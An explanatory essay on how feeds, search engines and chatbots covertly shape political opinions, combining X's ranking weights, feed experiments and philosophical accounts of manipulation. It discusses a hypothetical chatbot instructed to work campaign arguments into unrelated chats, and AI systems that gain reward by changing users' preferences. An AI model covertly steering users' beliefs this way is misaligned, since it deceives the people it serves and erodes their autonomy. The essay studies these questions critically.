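# Hidden influence of software on political opinions, and how to make its effects predictable

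## How software can change opinions without users noticing

Hidden influence is an effect of software on a user's opinions that the user does not notice, whether or not anyone intended it. The software involved is mostly everyday tools: social media feeds, search engines, chatbots, and writing assistants that suggest the next phrase. Each shows users a small part of far more material than anyone could read. Someone who reads forty posts about an election knows what they said and may have disagreed with half of them, but cannot see which posts were left out or why these forty were chosen.

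A feed is harder to criticize than a newspaper because each user sees a different one, and it changes many times a day. Newspaper editors also select what people read, and newspapers have changed minds, but every reader gets the same front page, so a critic can point to what it shows.

Most of the research concerns recommender systems, which select and order items, such as posts or videos, for each user. They produce algorithmic feeds. A chronological feed shows only posts from accounts the user follows, newest first. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, traces the shift towards algorithmic feeds in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). People at first saw posts from accounts they subscribed to, then also posts their contacts reshared, and now, increasingly, posts a model predicts they will react to. Twitter introduced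 its algorithmic feed in 2016, and TikTok's main page relies almost entirely on such predictions.

### How a recommender orders posts

A complex model can't examine every post on a large platform before a screen loads, so the software first gathers a smaller set of candidates. *TwERC* (2023) describes an advertising system at Twitter in which a fast filter cuts a pool that can contain billions of items to a few thousand. X, formerly Twitter, handles ordinary posts similarly. According to xAI's *X algorithm* (2026), the documentation that accompanies the published code, candidates come both from accounts the user follows and from accounts they don't. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an independent explanation of the version X published in August 2026, reports that of a few thousand candidates, 50 remain after scoring and 35 reach the screen.

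Next, a model estimates how likely this user is to take actions such as liking, replying to or sharing each candidate post. Such recorded actions, along with clicks and viewing time, are usually called engagement. The model bases its estimates on what similar users did with similar posts. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a paper on authenticity and filtering, calls this reasoning actuarial. An insurer similarly sets a young driver's premium based on the accidents of other young drivers.

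Narayanan argues that companies use engagement to choose which posts to show because it gives them feedback on every post. They may well want revenue, loyal users or even a healthier public debate, he says, but nobody has a good way to trace these outcomes back to the choice of one post for one person at one moment.

The last step turns the predictions into one number. The company gives each action a weight, the software multiplies each predicted probability by its weight, and the sum sets the post's place:

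score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

Suppose a like weighs 1 and a reply weighs 10. Post A, a picture of a sunset, has a 10% chance of a like from this user and a 1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.10 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.20. Post B, a jab at a politician, has a 3% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.03 × 1 + 0.04 × 10 = 0.43. Post B goes first, although the user is less than a third as likely to like it and the formula has no term for politics. Changing the reply weight, a single setting in a configuration file, can reverse the order. Post A goes first at any reply weight below about 2.3; at a weight of 2, it leads by 0.12 to 0.11.

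The invented ratio happens to match a real one. In X's August 2026 code, a reply weighed ten times as much as a like, and copying a post's link forty times as much. The proportions were different in the formula Twitter released in 2023, where a like counted for half a retweet and a reply for 27 retweets, according to *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. The weights can also change within months. Mick, a user who follows the code closely, found in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight for marking a post "not interested" went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in December, in four steps.

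These weights are multiplied by the predicted chance that a particular viewer will take each action, not by the number of people who have taken it. Many users of X misunderstood this. The August weights were −234 for reporting a post and 0.5 for liking it, and a false claim spread that one report cancels 468 likes. If a viewer has a one in a thousand chance of reporting a post, the post loses 0.234 points, which is more than it would gain from a 40% chance of a like.

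Other rules then adjust the sum. In the August code, posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75% of their score, and an author's second post keeps 62.5%. Separate rules can remove a post.

### Where influence can enter

The most obvious way software can change opinions is through the order in which it shows things. People stop scrolling before they reach the end of a feed, so they never see many of the posts ranked low. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds.

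Choosing which posts users see is a blunter method. A platform may leave a post out of the pool of candidates or demote it, showing it to fewer people without removing it. Even a small demotion can sharply reduce a post's reach. Narayanan simulated a post spreading from user to user through a network. Lowering each user's chance of seeing it by 10% hardly changed its reach, but lowering that chance by 20% cut its reach tenfold. The model is simplified, and he attaches no importance to the exact figures.

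X's August code also places a box of suggested accounts, "who to follow", in the sixth slot of the feed. Following one of them changes which posts the recommender considers a month later. It also changes the chronological feed, so part of the ranking's effect remains after a user switches the ranking off.

Writing assistants can influence what users write by suggesting wording. A user who accepts a suggested phrase about immigration sends it under their own name, and may later take it for their own view. A chatbot gives one written answer instead of a list of search results, and that answer can sway the user by what it includes or omits. Omissions are harder to notice, because every sentence in an answer about rent control may be true while the best argument on one side is missing.

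### What "surreptitious" can mean

Critics often call influence of this sort surreptitious, and they do not all mean the same thing by it.

Some people call influence hidden when the user does not notice it. A company can be fairly open about its software and still influence users in this way. X has published the weights in its recommendation algorithm, but probably few of its users have read them. Even a user who has would struggle to say which of their opinions the algorithm had changed.

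Others call software's influence hidden when its maker has not disclosed what the software does. The standard example is demotion, which means ranking a post lower in people's feeds. The poster's followers are unlikely to notice, because the post still appears in their feeds, and the poster cannot infer demotion from a small audience, because audience sizes vary widely anyway. Disclosure can also be partial. *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (Engadget, 2026) quotes John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, calling the code that X had released by then a "redacted" version. In August 2026, X added the code that governs a post's visibility and a tool that shows people the labels that might limit their reach, according to *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026).

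Software can also change opinions in ways its maker does not know about. Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but their gain in readers could have been smaller than twofold or larger than fourfold. Narayanan explains why in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*: a higher score changes who sees a post, and those readers' reactions change later scores. Only Twitter could know the actual gain, and only if it had run a test to measure it. A recommender is far from what programmers call a pure function, which does nothing except return a result, because its output changes the behaviour from which it next learns.

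Influence can be hidden from the user or from the company, and the remedies differ. An on-screen notice may help a user who is unaware of an effect, but it does nothing about an effect the company has never measured.

Software can influence opinions with or without anyone intending it. The subscriber boost was deliberate, because someone decided that certain people should reach a larger audience. X's August 2026 code also contains a deliberate filter, added because of Brazilian electoral law, that keeps certain posts out of recommendations during Brazil's 2026 elections. Other effects are by-products of optimising engagement and can arise without anyone wanting them. Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how likely users were to click on them, and misleading thumbnails, many of them sexualised, spread across the site. YouTube then switched to ranking videos by expected viewing time.

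In *Living Together*, the machine-learning researcher Lawrence (2017) argues that the by-products of software should be taken seriously. He writes that online communities where false news goes unquestioned came about with "no grand plan". When people think quickly, they prefer company and articles that confirm their prejudices, and software that learns from their clicks gives them more of both. He calls such software System Zero because he places it beneath the two systems into which psychologists often divide thought, the fast, unconscious System 1 and the slow, conscious System 2. Lawrence offers no measurements to support his argument, and he puts rather a lot of the blame on the software. Narayanan thinks it is a mistake to ask whether Twitter's users are too negative or its algorithm rewards negativity, because the effect arises from the two together.

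Deliberate steering is often easier to find by inspecting a system than influence that arises as a by-product. Steering may be a multiplier or a rule that a person can read, while a by-product may exist only in a trained model and its users' habits. This is roughly why Gregor Wiedemann and other experts, in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, thought one of X's releases was not very meaningful, since AI now does most of the selecting and the data behind it remain unclear. Accounts of manipulation disagree on whether either kind of influence wrongs the user.

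### The Facebook emotion experiment

An experiment about mood brought these questions to wide public attention. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014), by Adam Kramer of Facebook and Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock of Cornell University, describes the experiment. For one week in January 2012, it covered 689,003 people who had agreed only to Facebook's general data policy.

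The researchers tested whether the emotions in a person's feed affect the emotions in that person's own posts. They used software that counted a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word from a fixed list. For one group of users, each positive post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out each time the person loaded the feed. For another group, the same happened to negative posts. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds lost a comparable share of posts at random. The control groups had to be separate because 46.8% of posts contained positive words and only 22.4% contained negative ones, so removing a tenth of the positive posts takes out about twice as much of the feed as removing a tenth of the negative posts.

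When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When people saw fewer negative posts, their negative words fell by 0.07 points and their positive words rose by 0.06. A more noticeable change was that people who saw fewer positive posts wrote about 3% fewer words. Kramer and colleagues concluded that emotions spread through the network. They argued that even tiny effects matter on a site of that size, where they would add up to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. That estimate may be right, but the words people post are an imperfect guide to how they feel, since some people may simply have matched the tone around them.

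The paper appeared in June 2014. In July, the journal published an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, in which its editor-in-chief, Verma, wrote that the data collection may not have been fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out. He explained that Facebook, as a private company, was not bound by the federal rule on consent, and that Cornell's ethics board had decided that the study fell outside its programme because Facebook had run it for internal purposes.

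The Facebook study was surreptitious in all three senses. It relied on people not noticing, Facebook had not told them, and nobody knew beforehand which way the effect would go, since some researchers expected people to feel worse when their friends were happy. The study measured emotion words rather than political opinions, which later experiments, such as one on X's feed, tested directly.

### Reading the results of such experiments

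Earlier studies had already found that friends' moods rise and fall together. This is weak evidence that friends affect each other's moods, because they often live in the same town and have the same weather. A randomised experiment avoids this problem by assigning people to different versions of the system by chance. The groups are then alike on average in weather, temperament and everything else, so any later difference between them must come from the change in the system or from chance. Chance differences tend to shrink as the groups grow. Facebook had about 155,000 people in each group, and Kramer and colleagues checked that the groups had not differed in the week before the experiment. With groups this large, a difference of one word in a thousand can be clearly distinguished from chance, even though it is small.

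Researchers compare effects across studies that ask different questions by expressing them in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely answers spread around their average. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of people fall within one SD of the average. An effect of 0.2 SD would move a person from the middle of the group to a point above 58% of it. The main effects in the Facebook study were 0.02 SD, which would move the same person to a point above just under 51%. The paper reports 0.001 for the rise in negative words, but this is probably a misprint, because its test statistics imply about 0.01.

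Political experiments often measure affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other. They usually use a feeling thermometer, a scale from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm) that American election surveys have used since 1968. Someone who rates their own party 80 and the other party 25 has a gap of 55 points. If a new feed raises that person's rating of the other party by two points, the gap shrinks to 53. If gaps among the participants have a standard deviation (SD) of 25 points, the effect is 0.08 SD. Disagreement about policy needs separate questions, because a person with moderate views on taxes can still rate the other party 5.

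## Deciding when influence becomes manipulation

An experiment can show that a feed shifted its users' ratings by two points on a feeling thermometer, but not whether anyone wronged them, since good teachers change opinions too. Manipulation here means influence that wrongs the person influenced, and philosophers disagree about what makes it wrong.

Philosophers agree more about persuasion and coercion than about manipulation. Persuasion offers people reasons they can weigh, while coercion leaves them only one reasonable option, as when a gunman demands a wallet. Manipulation is neither, but the same is true of dressing smartly for a job interview, which sways people without giving them much of a reason and which hardly anyone objects to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised in March 2026) surveys accounts of what else manipulation requires.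 It separates the question of which influences are manipulative from that of when and why manipulation is wrong. Most philosophers try to answer the first question without using the word "wrong", so on some of their accounts manipulation needs a justification but may be justified.

Four invented cases make the accounts easier to compare.

1. The tilted search engine: its owners want a certain candidate to win. They move pages that favour her up a few places and tell nobody. Every page is genuine.
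2. The engagement ranker: a feed orders posts by predicted clicks and replies. After a year its users are more hostile to the other party than a chronological feed would have left them. Nobody at the company wanted this or knows about it.
3. The calming feed: a company secretly lowers posts that insult the other party, hoping that users will become less hostile. They do.
4. The campaigning chatbot: its operator supports a toll on driving into the city centre, and has instructed it to work arguments for the toll into conversations about recipes and holidays. Every argument is true.

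### Influence the user cannot see

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, the best-known account of online manipulation, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence. Their full definition requires that the influencer acts intentionally, that the influence is covert, and that it exploits a weakness in how the target decides. Covert means that the target is unaware of the influence and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. The weakness may be common, such as the habit of following the majority, or personal. They argue that a psychiatrist's advertisement on a health website is harmless, but that the same advertisement is manipulative if it goes to people whom an advertiser suspects of being depressed, at the hours when they are likely to feel worst.

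On this account, manipulation mainly harms the way a person decides, whatever the outcome. Susser and colleagues imagine someone whose lifelong bad habit vanishes overnight, leaving him glad but also confused and suspicious about the cause. Even well-meant manipulation therefore does some harm, though a large enough benefit can outweigh it. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, object that manipulation can leave a person's autonomy intact. They argue that whether a technology reduces people's autonomy must be tested, not inferred from a definition.

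The more direct objection is that people can sometimes see that they are being manipulated. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, borrows the case of a father who does not want his daughter to visit New York and keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She sees what he is doing but still cancels the trip. Klenk also describes Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising who is about to turn 30 and starts seeing advertisements for baby products. She knows why they appear and tries to ignore them, but begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

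Susser and colleagues had already considered open guilt trips, and they suspect that in most of them the manipulator is trying to hide the tactic and failing. Once people know about an influence, they can allow for it when they decide. Klenk answers that this makes manipulation depend on the victim. A car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride would stop being a manipulator as soon as the buyer saw through him, and a buyer who could have seen through him might even share the blame. This seems a little unfair to Susser and colleagues, who would still say that the salesman had attempted manipulation, and people can blame him for the attempt. Zaire is a harder case for them, because the advertisers hide almost nothing.

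The disagreement over whether manipulation has to be hidden matters to anyone who builds such systems. If it does, a notice that users understand can end the manipulation, but otherwise users may know about the influence and still be manipulated.

The view that manipulation is hidden influence remains common in research on chatbots. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which describes an interface for exposing chatbots' manipulative tactics, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user. This definition doesn't require the system to exploit a weakness, so it covers more systems than definitions that do.

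### Influence that leads reason astray

An older idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers brainwashing and subliminal advertising as films portray it, but almost nothing that happens on a phone. A looser reading covers every influence that is not an argument, including graphic pictures of the harm smoking does, which few people would call manipulative.

In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) examines an intermediate view, that a manipulator either bypasses or subverts a person's reasoning. In one of his examples, a 90-year-old patient wants a treatment that her doctor thinks would be wasted on her. He tells her truthfully that 10% of patients do not survive it, rather than that 90% do, and she turns it down. He has exploited a known flaw in how people respond to percentages, so her reasoning did not work as it should.

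Gorin thinks that even this version fails, and he gives a counterexample. Jacques believes that life would not be worth living if there were no God. His cousin James, who stands to inherit from him, presents him with the best arguments for atheism. Jacques thinks them over carefully, accepts them and kills himself. James didn't exploit a bias or interfere with Jacques's thinking, but Gorin holds that James still manipulated him. Gorin concludes that a person can manipulate someone using only good reasons or sound arguments.

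A defender of the reason-based view can reply that reason is supposed to find considerations that really justify an action, and that James led his cousin away from those. This reply may answer the objection from Jacques's case, but it does little to answer the objection from the campaigning chatbot if the toll is a good idea.

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) starts from the idea that manipulators lead people astray. He compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what a person thinks there is most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. Manipulating someone means trying to move one of these levers away from its ideal setting. In one of his examples, Jack and Jill are a couple deciding whose family to visit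 for the holidays. Jill gives in more easily when she is anxious, so Jack reminds her that her employer may be about to lay people off.

Noggle's account explains why a true statement can still be manipulative. A red herring can be true and still draw attention away from facts that bear on the decision. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) make the same point in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, with an example in which one person dissuades another from boarding a plane by mentioning real recent crashes.

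The account needs a standard for what counts as faulty, and philosophers disagree about whether it should be the influencer's own or an objective one. By the influencer's own standard, a fanatic who spreads panic he sincerely feels manipulates nobody, while by an objective standard, a well-meaning person with bad information may count as a manipulator. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle and others have defended the influencer's standard, several critics have defended an objective one, and Anne Barnhill suspects that ordinary usage is inconsistent.

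Nagging and peer pressure are also hard to classify, because they seem manipulative without tricking anyone. Some philosophers therefore count pressure that falls short of coercion as a separate kind of manipulation. An app that sends ten reminders in one evening might qualify. Noggle has since tried to explain both pressure and trickery with one theory, presented in a 2025 book and again in *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (Noggle, 2026). The theory is that manipulation works by getting people to make mistakes. Someone who gives in to nagging against their better judgement has made a mistake, just as someone who believes a lie has. It is not yet clear whether other philosophers will accept this explanation of pressure.

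### Indifference to people's reasons

Klenk defines manipulation by the manipulator's attitude instead of the effect on the victim. On his definition, someone manipulates a person when they aim to get that person to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregard whether the method shows the person any reasons there may be to do so. They would have used the method even if it had shown no such reasons. Klenk first called this disregard carelessness, but changed the word to indifference in *Rethinking Manipulation* because many manipulators plan with great care.

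His own example is a meditation app that sends its users reminders. The reminders are not manipulative if the designers chose them because they help users see why they might want to meditate. If the designers would have sent them anyway because they increase use of the app, the reminders are manipulative. A reviewer can look for the designers' reasons in a company's records. If the company released a change because it lengthened visits, and nobody asked what users got out of the extra time, the records more or less document the company's indifference.

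Critics can object that Klenk's definition counts far too much as manipulation. Most sellers do not much care whether they reveal reasons to a buyer, and parents of small children often don't care whether they reveal reasons to their children. Klenk accepts this consequence and replies that manipulation is not always wrong. The reply is consistent, but it means a system can meet his definition and still wrong nobody, so a reviewer also needs a second test of whether the indifference was acceptable in that particular case.

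### Whether nudges manipulate

Much the same argument arose over cafeterias long before most feeds were algorithmic. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the nudge, a change in how someone presents a choice that predictably alters behaviour without forbidding any option or much changing its cost. Putting fruit in front of the chocolate cake is a nudge. Critics call some nudges manipulative because they may work through habits of mind that the customer never notices.

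Defenders answer that something has to stand at the front of the counter. By the same reasoning, some post has to come first in a feed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a crowded underground train. Passengers cannot avoid bumping into one another, but that does not entitle Jones to bump a rival for a job off the train just before the doors close. Likewise, the need for some order in a feed does not justify any particular order.

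Susser and colleagues divide nudges by whether they are hidden and whether they exploit a weakness or help to correct one. Nutrition labels are open and encourage people to think. Placing fruit at eye level is plausibly manipulative, although better health may justify it. Even labels are not entirely neutral, since printing calories on a packet steers shoppers towards thinking about health rather than taste.

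The legal scholar Yeung (2016), in *‘Hypernudge’*, argues that personalised software has changed the scale of the problem. A speed hump nudges every driver in the same way, whereas a navigation app tracks each car and revises its advice when the driver ignores it. Yeung calls this second kind of nudge a hypernudge. It adjusts to the person's behaviour and to patterns across the whole population, sends data back to the company for other uses, and can reach millions of people at once. Yeung infers the power of hypernudges from how they are built rather than from measured effects, so her argument better shows why such systems need justifying than how much they influence people.

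Yeung also asks whether consent would make them acceptable, and considers two imaginary notices for a feed that favours certain politicians. The first says only that the algorithm serves Facebook's commercial success. She finds this inadequate because users wouldn't know what they were agreeing to. The second says that the feed encourages users to favour Facebook's preferred candidates. Someone who reads it and stays might be said to consent to the deception itself. But hardly anyone reads such notices, and she cites an estimate that reading every online privacy policy one accepts would take 244 hours a year.

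### Systems that intend nothing

Whoever puts fruit in front of the cake has a purpose, but a recommender may simply try thousands of arrangements and keep whichever gets the most clicks. People might call some of the arrangements it keeps manipulative if a person had picked them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several ways to describe such a system. One is to drop the requirement of intent, and another is to keep it and conclude that nothing manipulative has happened. Many people will dislike both. A compromise is to say that the software manipulates in a looser sense, or has a "manipulation-like" influence. Klenk's account is another option, because indifference to reasons is easy to find in software. The last is to blame designers who took too little care, which fits the philosopher Marcia Baron's view that a manipulator need only want to get their way and be reckless about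 how they do it.

*Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* proposes asking whether an influence is accidental rather than whether anyone intended it. This distinction seems useful for recommender systems. If a ranker keeps showing angry posts because they get replies, the resulting feed is not accidental, even though no one chose it.

Carroll and colleagues wrote their account for AI systems whose designers mean no harm. They describe four features that a system can have in any combination, rather than offering a single definition.

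The first is incentive. A system has an incentive to change users if changing them would raise its reward in training. Suppose its recommendations today affect what a user likes next month, and next month's clicks count towards its reward. The system could then raise its reward by changing what the user likes. It may never learn to do this, since it may have too little data.

The second is intent, which Carroll and colleagues define without supposing that software has a mind. A system intends an effect if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective. Their co-author Henry Ashton has proposed four conditions: the system has alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. The engagement ranker has alternatives and may benefit from hostile users, but it observes clicks and replies, not opinions.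 Under these conditions, it could therefore intend the replies without intending the hostility. Another possible test is to intervene, for example by removing the angriest posts. If the system then finds other ways to keep users just as angry, its influence looks more like planning. Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible whatever the tests show.

Covertness, the third feature, is a matter of degree, and asking users about it is unreliable because people tend to agree when an interviewer suggests that something influenced them. Judging harm, the fourth, requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, and the choice of comparison is political. Without the recommender, some users might have become more polarized, or moved to the left or the right. It is hard to say which of these changes a system should preserve.

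None of the four is easy to leave out. If intent were not required, a system that did something covert and harmful once, while trying out actions at random, would count as a manipulator. If harm were not required, a program that orders maths exercises so that pupils learn faster might count too, since its purpose is to change what pupils believe. Carroll and colleagues come closest to treating covertness as essential. They argue that people who know about an influence are persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they do not. Klenk's Zaire fits neither description, because she knows about the baby advertisements and does not welcome them, but nobody is forcing her to do anything. The best reply is probably that her knowledge is incomplete, because she understands targeting in general but not why this advertisement reached her on this evening.

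Klenk also questions whether machines could ever avoid manipulating people. To do so, they would have to aim to reveal reasons, and he thought most AI systems could not even grasp cause and effect. His doubt is plausible for a ranker that only outputs probabilities, but much less so for today's chatbots, which can explain why a fact supports a conclusion. Whether chatbots aim to reveal reasons still depends on how their makers trained and instructed them.

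### The four cases compared

The table applies each account as originally stated. The last column lists features, not a verdict, because Carroll and colleagues do not say how many of the four a system must have.

| Case | Hidden influence | Bypassing or subverting reason | Trickery | Indifference | Incentive, intent, covertness, harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted search engine | Yes | Yes, if users take a high place as a sign of quality | Yes | Yes | Covert; the owners supply the intent; harm disputed |
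| Engagement ranker | No, because nobody intends it | No, where the account requires intent | No, because nobody attempts it | Yes for the clicks, no for the opinions | Covert; incentive likely; intent needs testing; harm depends on the comparison |
| Calming feed | Probably, though perhaps justified | Probably not | No, if the hostility was excessive | Yes, unless the company picks posts that give users reasons | Covert; the company supplies the intent; possibly a benefit |
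| Campaigning chatbot | Yes, if it relies on users being off guard | No | Yes, if the arguments are irrelevant or one-sided | Depends on why the operator chose true arguments | Covert; the chatbot may itself plan; harm disputed |

The search engine is the easy case to judge. Yeung reports that the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, who coined "digital gerrymandering" for a platform secretly steering voters, thought the practice was clearly wrong but struggled to explain why. Noggle's account offers a fairly good explanation. The owners may sincerely believe that their candidate is better, but they know that users take the order of results to reflect relevance, and they rely on that mistake.

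The accounts differ most on the engagement ranker. On Klenk's definition, the company manipulates people into clicking, because it wants clicks and does not care whether users have reasons to give them. The hostility is an unintended by-product. If an analyst discovers the shift and the company leaves the ranking alone, then on Baron's view the company has become reckless, even though the code is identical. On these terms, a company could stay innocent by never measuring the effects of its software. Of the answers listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia, only the one that holds designers responsible for failing to take care clearly closes this loophole, so it seems the most useful for people who build feeds.

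The calming feed raises the question of how much a good purpose can excuse. Susser and colleagues would say that the secrecy does some harm even if everyone ends up happier. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) adds the practical concern that manipulation replaces the choices of people who know their own lives with those of outsiders who usually know less. On Noggle's account, the answer depends on what the other party is really like. Hiding insults brings users' feelings closer to the ideal if they thought the party nastier than it is, but misleads them if the insults were typical.

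Gorin describes a similar case in which a doctor words the figures to help a severely depressed patient choose what she would choose if she were well. He still counts this as manipulation, even though it helps her reasoning.

The campaigning chatbot's claims are true, but that does little to settle whether it manipulates the user. Researchers have since tested a chatbot of roughly this kind. Under Noggle's rule against irrelevant facts, the chatbot seems manipulative, because a road toll has nothing to do with a recipe. But he reads "relevant" broadly enough to include decisions a person will face later, and the user may be voting on the toll in a month. Klenk would ask whether the operator would have switched to a false argument if it had worked better. Susser and colleagues could point to their discussion of advertisements disguised as ordinary posts, which reach people while they are busy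 with something else and have less attention to spare for judging a pitch.

Some philosophers take disagreements like these as a sign that no definition will work. Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation is a cluster of features, none of them necessary, with no clear boundary separating it from ordinary influence. Barnhill concludes that for many purposes it is better to identify the feature that led someone to call an influence manipulative, and ask whether that feature is a problem.

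### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can work in Barnhill's way without first choosing an account.

1. What change in users did anyone at the company want, and what did they train the system to increase?
2. Could a user who tried to find out about the influence do so?
3. Does the effect shrink when users know about it?
4. Does the system work by giving people reasons, or through a bias, a mood or a moment of distraction?
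5. Would its makers have used the same method if it had given users no good reasons at all?
6. Are users worse off, and compared with what?
7. If nobody intended the effect, who could have foreseen it, and did they look?

The first and third questions have factual answers, which a reviewer can get from documents and from an experiment run with and without a notice. The second is partly factual, but someone has to decide how much effort is reasonable to expect of a user. The fifth and seventh require the reviewer to infer people's motives and diligence. Internal records help, though a reviewer can rarely tell from them what a team would have done in other circumstances.

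The fourth and sixth depend most on judgement. Noggle admits there is no procedure for deciding which facts are relevant, and that reasonable people disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or mere annoyance. Asking users whether they approve of how they have changed helps with the sixth, but a successful manipulator may also have changed what they approve of. A system can also comply with the law and still wrong its users. Two careful reviewers could agree on every fact about the calming feed and still reach opposite verdicts, because only one of them thinks the insults were newsworthy.

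## Measuring whether a ranked feed changes opinions

The best recent model for testing whether a feed changes its users' opinions is a randomised experiment on X, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran it in the summer of 2023 without the company's help, which was possible because X offered every user both an algorithmic feed ("For you") and a chronological one ("Following").

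### How the X experiment worked

The polling company YouGov recruited Americans from its panel who said they used X at least several times a month. In July 2023 they answered a survey about their party, their feelings towards both parties and their use of X, including which feed they normally used. About 76% used the algorithmic feed, which was X's default, and 24% used the chronological one.

Gauthier and colleagues then randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds. They offered $2.50 to everyone who stayed on the assigned feed and took a second survey about seven weeks later. In all, 4,965 people completed that survey.

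The researchers assigned feeds without regard to which one people already used, so the study contains two experiments. About half of the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed moved to the algorithmic one, which tested the effect of switching the algorithm on. About half of the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed moved to the chronological one, which tested the effect of switching it off. The researchers compared only people who started on the same feed.

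Participants can spoil a trial by ignoring their assigned feed or dropping out. About 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. Because people may overstate this, the researchers also paid some of them to run a browser extension that recorded the actual setting, and 89% of that group were on the assigned feed. The main analysis counts everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, even if they didn't keep to its feed. This rule, called intention to treat, slightly understates the effect of using a feed. Excluding people who didn't keep to their feed would be worse, because people who put up with a feed they dislike may differ from those who don't.

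The dropout rate was slightly higher among people who had to change feeds (22.7%) than among those who did not (20.9%). If the people most annoyed by the new feed had left, the results from those who stayed would have been misleading. Gauthier and colleagues calculated the highest and lowest effects that such dropout could have produced, and concluded that it did not explain their results.

### What moved and what did not

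Switching the algorithm on moved an index of all the questions about policy and current political news 0.12 standard deviations (SD) in a conservative direction. That shift would make a person from the middle of the group more conservative than about 55% of it. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, runs from 0.04 to 0.21 SD. Switching the algorithm off moved the same index by 0.02 SD, which is not distinguishable from zero.

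The table gives the answers used to calculate the index, along with two measures of behaviour. The figures are percentages, except in the priorities row, which gives an average score out of 100.

| | Stayed on chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed on algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares Republicans' policy priorities | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Calls the investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
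| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Zelensky | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Uses X no less than before | 76.8 | 82.1 | 80.5 | 78.9 |

Before rounding, the effects of switching on were 4.7 points for policy priorities such as inflation, immigration and crime, 5.5 for the Trump investigations, 7.4 for Zelensky and 3.7 for following a conservative account. Chance could easily explain each difference between the last two columns. The lack of clear differences is not due to a small sample, since this half of the study had three times as many participants as the other. The published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.04 SD, so the study would very likely have detected a reversal of 0.12 SD.

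Neither switch changed people's party identification or affective polarization. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that such loyalties are too rigid to shift in a few weeks.

Most of the change in opinion seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed. The researchers warn that their sample was too small to test these differences reliably.

The browser extension also saved the first 100 posts that each participant would have seen under each setting, and a language model labelled them. Conservative posts rose from 14.6% of the chronological feed to 17.1% of the algorithmic one, and liberal posts rose from 32.0% to 33.0%. Liberal posts still outnumbered conservative posts by nearly two to one in the algorithmic feed, in a sample with more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans. The sources changed more than the political balance did. News organisations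 supplied 26.7% of posts in the chronological feed but 11.3% in the algorithmic one, while the share from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%.

This tilt does not prove that X's owner, Elon Musk, wanted it. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes a similar pattern from before Twitter became X, when the engagement-based feed showed right-leaning accounts more often than their follower counts would predict, and left-leaning accounts less often. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi says the shift in opinion may be a by-product of ranking for attention. He adds that the same kind of ranking could favour a different side in another country.

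### The Facebook and Instagram experiments of 2020

Until the X study, the main evidence on how feeds affect opinions came from a partnership between Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and outside academics during the 2020 US election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*) moved consenting users of both platforms from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one for three months, starting in late September.

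People with the new feed spent much less time on the platforms, and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that on Facebook the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half. The researchers had expected polarization, knowledge of the campaign and political participation to fall, but they detected no change in any of them.

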